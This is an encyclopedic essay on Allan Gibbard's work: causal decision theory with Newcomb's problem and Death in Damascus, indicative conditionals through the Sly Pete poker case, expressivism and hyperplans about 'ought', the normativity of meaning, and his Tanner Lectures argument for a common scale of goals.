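Gibbard and Harper argued that U is the right guide because a rational person weighing an act asks what would happen if they did it. Taking one box would give Ann good evidence that she was rich without making her richer. In *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, Gibbard adds that one must use the same beliefs to assess every option. If Ann is 90 percent sure that the closed box holds the million, she can expect $900,000 from one box and $901,000 from both. If she is 10 percent sure, she can expect $100,000 from one and $101,000 from both. Using V means comparing the $900,000 with the $101,000, and so judging each option by a different estimate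 of what the closed box contains.

Gibbard and Harper thought the same conflict could arise without a mysterious predictor. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two isolated players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If Ann plays against a twin who thinks just as she does, her cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate too. But it doesn't cause her twin to cooperate, so U is higher for betrayal.

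Evidential theorists object that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. If two-boxers are so smart, they ask, why aren't they rich? Gibbard and Harper answered that a good predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. The two-boxers never had a chance to take the million, because the predictor had not put it in the box.

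In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis agreed that taking both boxes is rational but doubted that this reply could convert anyone, and he called the dispute a standoff. Suppose a predictor promises a million to people he predicts will choose irrationally by the evidential theorist's own standard. The promise would make choosing that way excellent news, and therefore rational by that standard, so nobody can coherently make such a promise. Evidential theorists can therefore consistently deny that a known policy of rewarding irrationality could leave them poorer.

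Lewis may have conceded too much. Gibbard and Harper also discussed a version in which both boxes are clear. Once Ann can see what is in them, both V and U are higher for taking both boxes. If the predictor leaves the million only for people he expects to leave the thousand behind, evidential theorists will usually find an empty box, so they also need to explain why they aren't rich. Lewis's argument concerns what people can expect when they choose, though, and by then Ann has already seen the money.

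*Two-boxing is irrational* gives a different argument for taking one box, based on what a two-boxer could be aiming at. Ann's aim can't be to get the most money, since she thinks she will get more if she takes one box. It can only be to get more than she *would* if she took one box. The paper's central principle is that such an aim justifies an act only if it yields some further aim that one can state without "would". For instance, a negotiator determined to beat the million a rival would have earned thereby acquires the aim of earning more than a million. Ann acquires no such aim that favors taking two boxes. But Gibbard and Harper have little reason to accept the principle, since on their view deliberation consists of comparing what would happen under each option.

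A causal theorist can still favor becoming a one-boxer before the predictor acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, this may be rational even if taking one box remains irrational when the time comes.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has the higher U whatever Ann expects to do. Gibbard contributed a case in which what the agent expects to do changes which act has the higher U. His mother had told him the story when he was a child. According to the web page *Death in Damascus*, the case appears in the published paper but not in the freely available 1976 draft.

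A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper added that Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier from very reliable predictions of where the man would be. The man knows this, and he will die only if he is in the city named in the book.

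Let *q* be the probability he assigns to the book naming Damascus. His chance of surviving is 1 − *q* if he stays and *q* if he goes to Aleppo. Suppose *q* starts at 0.6, so Aleppo looks safer. As he becomes convinced he will go there, he has to conclude that the book probably names Aleppo. If *q* falls to 0.1, Damascus looks much safer. But once he settles on Damascus, *q* rises again.

Gibbard and Harper concluded that the man has no stable choice, because deciding on either city would give him strong reason to prefer the other. Harper proposed in the mid-1980s that people should choose only "ratifiable" options, meaning those that still look best when one supposes one has decided on them. Weirich (1988), in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, counts this among the most elegant proposals for dealing with the instability. Neither city is ratifiable, but tossing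 a fair coin to decide is. Gibbard pointed out in 1992 that if the man expects to toss the coin, *q* is one half, and simply going to either city has the same expected utility as tossing.

Arif Ahmed based an objection on the tie in 2014. Suppose the man has no coin and someone offers to sell him the use of one. At *q* = ½, U gives him no reason to pay even a penny, which Ahmed called absurd. James Joyce, Gibbard's colleague at Michigan, replied that although the man will die in whichever city he picks and would survive in the other, he can't tell in advance which is which. By his own estimate, each city already gives him an even chance of survival, so he would be paying for a chance he already has.

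Joyce's answer follows from the theory, but it is hard to accept. If the predictor always predicts correctly which city people will pick but can't predict a coin toss, about half of those who toss will live and everyone who picks will die. Harper writes in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* that he would be unwilling to just pick against a perfect predictor. Gibbard writes in the same book that he is baffled about what to say on decision instability.

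Andy Egan devised a related case in 2007. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, and can press a button that kills all of them. He thinks he probably isn't one, so U is higher for pressing, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press. One remedy is to judge pressing by what Paul would believe about its effects if he learned that he had pressed. Melissa Fusco points out that this remedy replaces P(A □→ O) with P(A □→ O | A). By the equation above, P(A □→ O | A) equals P(O | A), so the remedy turns U back into V. Gibbard rejects it because it again uses different beliefs to assess different options.

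In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares used Gibbard's story to argue for functional decision theory. On that theory, people should ask which output of their decision procedure would have the best results, including any results that come about through predictions based on that procedure.

### What would have happened?

U depends on counterfactuals, and Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, disputed Gibbard and Harper's claims about which counterfactuals are true in Newcomb's problem and how probable they are. Ann might reason, "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so I would be a millionaire." English allows such "backtracking" from an act to its past. We can say of a man who is obsessive about his sleep that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. If Ann reads her counterfactuals that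 way, U will be higher for taking one box.

Gibbard and Harper excluded backtracking by holding the past fixed when considering what would follow from an act. They can stipulate this reading even if English speakers don't always use it, but they have to show that it is the right one for making choices. Their best reason is that Ann can no longer affect the prediction.

Lewis worried instead that there may be no fact about what would have happened. Suppose Ben can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If he declines and nobody tosses the coin, it may be true neither that he would have lost $99 by taking the bet nor that he would have lost $100. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that if both counterfactuals are certainly false, each gets a probability of zero, so U is zero and the theory wrongly permits the bet.

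To fix this, Lewis used counterfactuals about chances. Even if it isn't settled how the coin would have landed, heads would have had a chance of one half, so Ben can calculate an expected loss of $99.50. Lewis's formula gives the same results as Gibbard and Harper's wherever there is a fact about what each act would lead to. The objection therefore requires a more general formula but leaves the main idea intact.

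Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory, which he accepts, differs from causal decision theory and is better. Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory all either stated it in terms of counterfactuals or, in Brian Skyrms's case, accepted that it could be stated that way. Gallow seems to be right about the history. But Gibbard too thinks "causal" is a poor name, and he prefers "instrumental expected utility" for U and "auspiciousness" for V. Nodding doesn't *cause* one to be indicating agreement, but if one were to nod, one would be indicating agreement, and that might matter to whether one should nod. If causal theorists count such cases, as Gibbard does, the remaining dispute is almost entirely about the name.

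### Interpreting Savage

Economists usually learn Leonard Savage's 1954 version of decision theory, in which a person lists the possible states of the world and considers what each act would lead to in each state. The states must be independent of the acts, and Gibbard and Harper used the biblical story of David and Bathsheba to show why. David wants Bathsheba but fears that taking her would provoke a revolt. He would rather have her whether or not there is a revolt, but it doesn't follow that he should take her, because whether there is a revolt depends on what he does.

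"Independent" can mean that the act doesn't affect the state, or that the act provides no evidence about the state. Gibbard and Harper showed that Savage's method yields U under the causal meaning and V under the evidential one. When Gibbard asked decision theorists which Savage had intended, they split about evenly. Gibbard told Adler and Weymark that he thought Savage must have meant causal independence. He therefore saw himself as interpreting Savage's theory rather than offering an alternative to it.

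Gibbard and Joyce presented the theory to economists in "Causal Decision Theory" (1998), a chapter in the *Handbook of Utility Theory*. Adler suggested in the interview that economists already reason causally without saying so, and would take both boxes and betray the twin. Gibbard agreed completely. Statisticians surprised him more, because when he looked through his late father-in-law's statistics books for an account of why controlled experiments reveal causes, he found almost nothing. Judea Pearl and a group at Carnegie Mellon University later supplied such an account, and Gibbard did little further work on the question.

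### Sly Pete's poker hand

Philosophers distinguish indicative conditionals from counterfactuals. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is indicative, and almost everyone accepts it because someone shot Kennedy. Far fewer people accept the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have", which suggests that a second assassin was waiting. In "Two Recent Theories of Conditionals" (1981), Gibbard argued that the two kinds have remarkably little in common apart from much of their logic.

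His main example is a poker game on a Mississippi riverboat. Sly Pete must either fold or call, which means matching his opponent Stone's bet and comparing hands. Gibbard's henchman Zack has seen Stone's hand and signaled it to Pete. A second henchman, Jack, has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is worse. Both henchmen then have to leave the room. Zack later sends Gibbard a note reading "If Pete called, he won", since Pete knew Stone's hand and would call only if he could beat it. Jack's note reads "If Pete called, he lost."

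Gibbard can trust both notes and conclude that Pete folded. But if the notes state ordinary propositions, they seem to contradict each other, so at least one should be false. Calling either one false would be arbitrary, because each man reasoned correctly from true information. Someone who knew everything would know that Pete had folded and would have no use for either note.

One could instead hold that "if Pete called, he won" states a different proposition depending on what the speaker knows. Gibbard could then believe both notes without contradiction. But he can understand and use Zack's note without knowing what Zack saw, which would be odd if the proposition it stated depended on what Zack saw.

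Following the philosopher Ernest Adams, Gibbard concluded that someone who says the sentence is expressing a high conditional probability that Pete won, given that he called, rather than stating an ordinary proposition. This is consistent with Lewis's proof, which rules out a proposition whose probability always matches the conditional probability, but doesn't rule out expressing the conditional probability itself.

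The counterfactual "If Pete had called, he would have won" is false, because Pete had the worse hand. Gibbard was less sure about "If Pete calls, he'll win", said before Pete decides. He set such sentences about the future aside in 1981, but in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* he leans toward treating them like counterfactuals. On that reading, Zack should doubt the sentence, since Stone's hand is strong and Pete's is probably worse. If Zack means that calling would be a sign of a winning hand, Gibbard thinks he would do better to say, "If Pete calls, that will mean he's going to win."

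## What "ought" means: the books on normative judgment

### Moore and Ayer

Gibbard explains "ought" much as he explained "If Pete called, he won", by the state of mind a speaker expresses with it. Philosophers call this approach expressivism. He starts from an argument that G. E. Moore published in 1903. If we define "what you ought to do" as "what would make you happiest", then "You ought to do what would make you happiest" means only that what would make you happiest would make you happiest. But people can understand the original sentence and still reject it. Moore thought that every definition of a moral word in terms of natural facts, the kind that science studies, fails in this way.

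The version Gibbard finds powerful concerns disagreement. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2006) explains that two people could agree on every finding of science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. Neither need be ignorant, illogical or confused about words, so their disagreement doesn't seem to be about a scientific fact.

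Moore concluded that they disagree about a non-natural fact. Gibbard finds this obscure, and doubts that evolution could have given us the power to detect such facts. In 1936 A. J. Ayer proposed that someone who says "Lying is wrong" is expressing a feeling, roughly "Boo for lying!", rather than reporting it. If Ann were only reporting that she opposes lying, Ben could answer "Lying isn't wrong" without contradicting her, because he would only be reporting that he doesn't oppose it.

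Gibbard adopted Ayer's strategy but not his focus on emotion. People can be jealous and still ask whether they ought to be, so judging must be different from feeling. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) agrees with Moore's followers that normative words have no straight definition in natural terms, but he thinks more can be said about what they mean.

None of this rules out a natural condition that applies to all the acts we ought to do and no others. Gibbard told Adler and Weymark that he expects there is one. But people who argue over what it is need a shared meaning for "ought" that doesn't already favor one side.

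### Norms for acts and feelings

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard proposed that calling an act, a belief or a feeling rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. On his account, to call an act morally wrong is to say, roughly, that it would make sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it, so one can think an act foolish without thinking it wrong.

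Gibbard also speculated about how people came to accept norms. Suppose Ben takes the piece of cake Ann was hoping for. She feels a flash of resentment, which may fade once she reflects that he had as much right to it as she did. If it doesn't, other people may persuade her that it is misplaced. Gibbard suggests that our ancestors evolved this ability to govern feelings through language partly because misplaced resentment could do them serious harm. If he is right, there is a state of mind that normative words could express, but it takes a further argument to show that they do express it.

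Gibbard has since changed his analysis of wrongness. His former student Howard Nye pointed out that guilt and resentment are responses to an act already done, while someone deciding what to do needs a feeling about an act not yet done. In *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, Gibbard accepts Nye's proposal that an act is wrong if one must feel obligated not to do it. Suppose a father can save a group of people only by sacrificing his daughter, and that this would be the right thing to do. Gibbard thinks the father should feel obligated beforehand to make the sacrifice, but perhaps shouldn't feel guilty afterward if he saves her instead. He admits he is puzzled about why the father should have the first feeling but perhaps not the second.

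Simon Blackburn, another leading expressivist, doubts that judging a feeling unwarranted requires a special normative state of mind. He suggests it might be enough that one can't stand by the feeling without shame. Gibbard replies that one can think a feeling unwarranted without being ashamed of it. He concedes that if no special state exists, something like Blackburn's looser account may be the best available.

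### If lying is wrong

Peter Geach raised the best-known problem for expressivism in the 1960s, and credited the point to the logician Gottlob Frege. Gibbard illustrates it with a father's argument:

- If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
- Lying is wrong.
- Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. On Ayer's view, the father boos lying when he states the second premise. But he doesn't boo it in the first, which even someone who saw nothing wrong with lying could accept. If "lying is wrong" has a different meaning in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow.

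Gibbard's solution is to describe every sentence by which pairs (*w*, *n*) it rules out, where *w* is a complete way the world might be and *n* is a complete system of norms, which classifies every possible act as forbidden, optional or required. "Snow is white" rules out pairs because of their *w*, and "Lying is wrong" rules out pairs because of their *n*. "Ben did something wrong" depends on both. For example, it rules out any pair in which all Ben did was lie and the norms allow lying.

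For the father's argument, only the norms matter:

| Lying | Getting your brother to lie | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Neither premise |
| Forbidden | Allowed | The first premise |
| Allowed | Forbidden | The second premise |
| Allowed | Allowed | The second premise |

The premises rule out every row except the first, and in that row getting your brother to lie is forbidden. So anyone who accepts the premises has already ruled out everything the conclusion rules out. "Lying is wrong" makes the same contribution in both premises, and the same test of validity works for purely factual arguments.

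### Caesar at the Rubicon

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced norms with contingency plans, plans for situations one may never face. For example, Ann considers whether Caesar ought to have crossed the Rubicon, the river he led his army over to begin a civil war, by imagining herself in his situation and working out what to do. If she decides not to cross, she thereby thinks that he ought not to have crossed.

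Gibbard told Adler and Weymark that even if Ann couldn't possibly be Caesar, it is enough that she could conceivably get evidence that she was. For example, people whom a hospital mixed up as babies can have well-supported beliefs about who they are that couldn't possibly be true.

Plans make it easier to see what a normative disagreement is. Ann and Ben don't disagree if she plans to cross a river on her vacation and he plans to stay home on his, but they do if they make opposite plans for being in Caesar's situation. A person can also disagree with their earlier self. In one of Gibbard's examples, Pluto betrays his friend Minerva to get rich and builds a fancy house. Then, in a fit of remorse, he cancels the insurance and burns the house down. It is hard to believe that he made no mistake, because if burning the house was fine, betraying Minerva was not.

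Gibbard extends the idea to beliefs and feelings, although nobody can choose those directly. Scientists often plan their statistical analysis before an experiment, and so plan what to believe given each possible result. Gibbard thinks it was rational for David Hume, writing before Darwin, to believe that living things were designed. This judgment is a plan for what to believe if he has only Hume's evidence. He adds that people can't form intentions at will either. Intentions respond to judgments about what it makes sense to do, much as beliefs respond to judgments about what it makes sense to believe.

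### The missing "not"

Nicholas Unwin raised a problem about negation, first against Blackburn in 1999 and then against Gibbard's norms in 2001. It applies equally to plans:

| Ann's view | In terms of plans |
|---|---|
| She thinks she ought to apologize | She plans to apologize |
| She doesn't think she ought to apologize | She doesn't plan to apologize |
| She thinks she ought not to apologize | She plans not to apologize |
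| She thinks it's not the case that she ought to apologize | ? |

In the last row, Ann thinks it would be okay not to apologize. This requires more than having no plan to apologize, since she might never have considered the question. It doesn't require planning not to apologize, because she may think that apologizing would be okay too.

Gibbard replies that to think an option okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it, so in the last row Ann rules out preferring to apologize. To make the logic work, he imagines a "hyperplan", a plan so complete that it either permits or rejects every option in every conceivable situation. Thinking that one ought to apologize rules out every hyperplan that permits not apologizing, while thinking it is not the case that one ought to apologize rules out all the others.

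Jamie Dreier questioned this in a 2006 symposium on the book. He asked what distinguishes someone who is indifferent between two options from someone who is undecided, since neither prefers one to the other. Gibbard can't just answer that the indifferent person believes both are okay, because that belief is what he is trying to explain. In his lectures of the same year, Gibbard answered that deciding has two stages. People first form their preferences and then, if the best options tie, pick one. Someone who is indifferent has finished the first stage, while someone who is undecided has not. The two also tend to behave differently. If Ann were indifferent between apologizing and not, offering her a dollar to apologize would lead her to do it, but it might not if she were undecided.

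Mark Schroeder made a deeper objection in *Being For* (2008). Believing that it is raining conflicts with believing that it isn't, because both are the same attitude, held toward contents that can't both be true. Gibbard relies on a conflict between two different attitudes, preferring an option and ruling out that preference. Schroeder thinks an expressivist has to explain why such attitudes conflict rather than assume that they do.

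Gibbard answered Schroeder in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012). He takes disagreement as basic, for beliefs as well as plans, and uses it to explain negation. On his account, to accept that something is not so is to disagree with accepting that it is. This treats plans and beliefs alike but leaves the conflict unexplained, so it is unlikely to satisfy anyone who shares Schroeder's demand for an explanation. Gibbard's formal apparatus has held up better than his explanation of it. In *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, Seth Yalcin explores ways of keeping hyperplans as a model of normative thought while dropping Gibbard's account of what they represent.

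### Can normative claims be true?

In 1990 Gibbard denied that normative claims are true or false. He dropped the denial after deciding he understood only a "deflationary" notion of truth, on which calling a claim true amounts to agreeing with it. He told Marshall that Ayer, who held the same view of truth, should also have accepted moral truths. We can't reply "How true!" to someone who says "Boo for slavery!", but Gibbard regards this as merely a rule of usage. He now thinks that "Torture for fun is wrong" is as true as anything could be.

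If so, it can be hard to see how he still differs from Moore. Gibbard answers that Moore explained normative thought by starting with normative facts that our thoughts represent, while he himself starts with planning.

Tristram McPherson argues in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* that expressivists don't need deflationary truth and might do better without it. Gibbard replies in the same volume that his own notion of truth is only mostly deflationary. He counts a claim as fully true or false only if someone with an opinion on everything would have to agree or disagree with it. "Torture for fun is wrong" meets this condition, but "If Pete called, he won" does not, because someone who knew that Pete had folded would neither agree nor disagree. The refinement is useful because Gibbard no longer has to say that every sentence people can properly assert is true or false.

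### Plus and quus

A referee for the 1990 book, who turned out to be the philosopher John McDowell, sent Gibbard to Kripke's book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Call her Ann, and suppose she now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125, but a skeptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

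Every sum Ann has ever done fits both functions, so her past answers don't show that she meant addition. Her tendency to answer 125 doesn't show this either, because people who mean addition can still tend to make mistakes. Kripke observed that if Ann means addition, she *should* answer 125, whether or not she will.

Gibbard lectured on the subject at Princeton in 1991, then got stuck for two decades. In *Meaning and Normativity*, he argues that claims about meaning are claims about which sentences one ought to accept. To say that Ann means addition by "+" is to say, among other things, that she ought to accept "68 + 57 = 125". On Gibbard's account of "ought", saying so amounts to planning to accept the sentence if one is Ann. Morton (2014), in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, describes such planning as partly giving oneself instructions, in this case to continue with plus rather than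 quus.

Facts about how Ann uses "+" still matter. Gibbard compares them to a threatening sky, which is a reason to carry an umbrella. But the conclusion that one ought to carry an umbrella doesn't just describe the sky.

Evers distinguishes the book's claim that statements about meaning entail "ought" statements from its more ambitious claim that the concept of meaning can be fully defined in normative and natural terms. For the second claim, Gibbard begins with synonymy. A French speaker's "La neige est blanche" means roughly the same as "Snow is white" because the two sentences are built in corresponding ways from words governed by the same "oughts". Given the same evidence, a French speaker ought to accept the first sentence whenever an English speaker ought to accept the second.

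This can clarify some real disputes, such as the one among philosophers over what physicists before Einstein meant by "mass". How those physicists used the word may not settle the question. Gibbard suggests that the dispute is partly about which sentences to accept if one is a nineteenth-century physicist whose evidence supports special relativity.

Paul Boghossian objects in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* that the "ought" comes from belief rather than meaning. If Ann ought to accept "68 + 57 = 125", that may just be because she ought to believe that 68 + 57 = 125. Paul Horwich argues in the same volume that purely natural facts about a word's use can account for its meaning. Gibbard now concedes that Horwich's explanation is as eligible as his own. He had already told Marshall that he had no conclusive argument against defining meaning in scientific terms. Gibbard's thesis is therefore best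 taken as a proposal for understanding talk of meaning, and the case of "mass" supports it better than any proof does.

Anandi Hattiangadi argues that the proposal undermines expressivism itself. Expressivists explain "ought" by saying which state of mind it expresses, which is a claim about meaning. If claims about meaning only express plans, she argues, the explanation is spurious. She also thinks the theory does nothing to explain how thoughts can be about anything.

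Gibbard can reply that much of his psychology of planning is factual and doesn't depend on claims about what words mean. But he needs a claim about meaning to connect that psychology to the word "ought", and by his own account such a claim is normative. He can consistently accept this, but then he can't explain normative language without making normative claims.

### A common scale of goals

Gibbard gave the Tanner Lectures at Berkeley in 2006 and published them as *Reconciling Our Aims* (2008). In them he asked what follows if moral questions are about how to live with each other. He started from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's ideal of living by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon meant this as an alternative to utilitarianism, but Gibbard argued that it leads to something close to utilitarianism.

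In one of Gibbard's examples, two canoes have capsized. A father on the bank can save either his own child, from the far canoe, or another man's two children, from the near one. Many people think he may save his own. Gibbard then supposes that the two fathers had made an agreement beforehand, when each was equally likely to be the one on the bank.

| Agreement | Father on the bank loses | Absent father loses | Expected loss for each, beforehand |
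|---|---|---|---|
| Save your own child first | 0 children | 2 children | 1 child |
| Save as many as you can | 1 child | 0 children | ½ child |

The second agreement gives both fathers better prospects, even though each cares more about his own children. Suppose each counts saving his own child as 3 and saving another man's child as 1. A father on the bank would save his own child, since 3 is more than the 2 he would get from saving two of the other man's. But beforehand, the first agreement is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 to each father, and the second is worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4. Both therefore have worse prospects, by their own goals, if each will pursue those goals when the time comes.

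Gibbard generalized this using a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If ethical rankings are coherent and favor whatever is better for everyone, Harsanyi showed, the ethical value of a prospect is a weighted sum of how good it is for each person. Scanlon doubts that any single notion of a person's good can serve this purpose. Suppose Ida wants a big funeral, as people Gibbard met in Ghana did, while Jay thinks one would do him no good even if he were Ida. They can't both be right about what is good for Ida, and it isn't obvious how to choose between their views.

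Gibbard therefore used "goal-scales", which measure everything a person aims at while keeping to the social contract, including the good of others. If people's scales differ, there will be cases like the canoes, in which everyone could do better on their own scale by adopting a shared one. Gibbard argued that anyone could reasonably reject a contract that wasteful. Now let v₁, …, vₙ be the values of a prospect on each person's scale. If no available prospect is better for someone without being worse for someone else, then under certain conditions there are weights for which the chosen prospect maximizes

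w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

This weighted sum can serve as everyone's common scale.

John Broome, who commented on the lectures, objected that this isn't Harsanyi's theorem. He called it the "Tangent Theorem", a result economists had long known, and denied that it establishes Gibbard's conclusion. The theorem concerns only a single set of options, which leaves a gap. Suppose an egalitarian always gives Ann and Ben equal amounts of whatever they aim at, *a* for Ann and *b* for Ben.

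| What is possible | Equal shares | Weighted sum that equal shares maximize |
|---|---|---|
| a + b is at most 10 | 5 each | a + b |
| a + 3b is at most 12 | 3 each | a + 3b |

The egalitarian maximizes some weighted sum in each case, as the theorem requires, but the sum differs from case to case. So the theorem alone doesn't show that the egalitarian has a fixed scale of goals.

Gibbard replied that people must agree to the contract before they know much about what will be possible. In this example, if the two situations are equally likely, equal shares give Ann and Ben an expected 4 each. If Ben instead gets all 10 in the first situation and Ann gets all 12 in the second, Ann's expected share is 6 and Ben's is 5. Both expected shares are higher, so the egalitarian policy looks wasteful after all.

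The reply works if people have to accept or reject the contract in advance. But under the better policy somebody always ends up with nothing, and an egalitarian will say that this person can still reasonably object. Gibbard thinks it would hardly be a contract if people could renegotiate whenever they learned something new. That is a good point about contracts, but Scanlon's test concerns reasonable objections, and it isn't obvious that agreeing in advance removes them.

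Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't determine the weights. Gibbard favors equal weights, but he acknowledges that David Gauthier would give more weight to people with a stronger bargaining position. Connie Rosati suggests in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* that Gibbard's argument may persuade only those already inclined toward utilitarianism.

While shortening the book for publication, Gibbard cut a passage explaining that the common scale is for judging moral codes, and reviewers then took him to be defending direct utilitarianism. He told Adler and Weymark that the cut was "a bad decision". On his view, the best code depends partly on how far people would follow it. If too few parents could bring themselves to leave their own child in the water, the best code might allow the father on the bank to save his own child.
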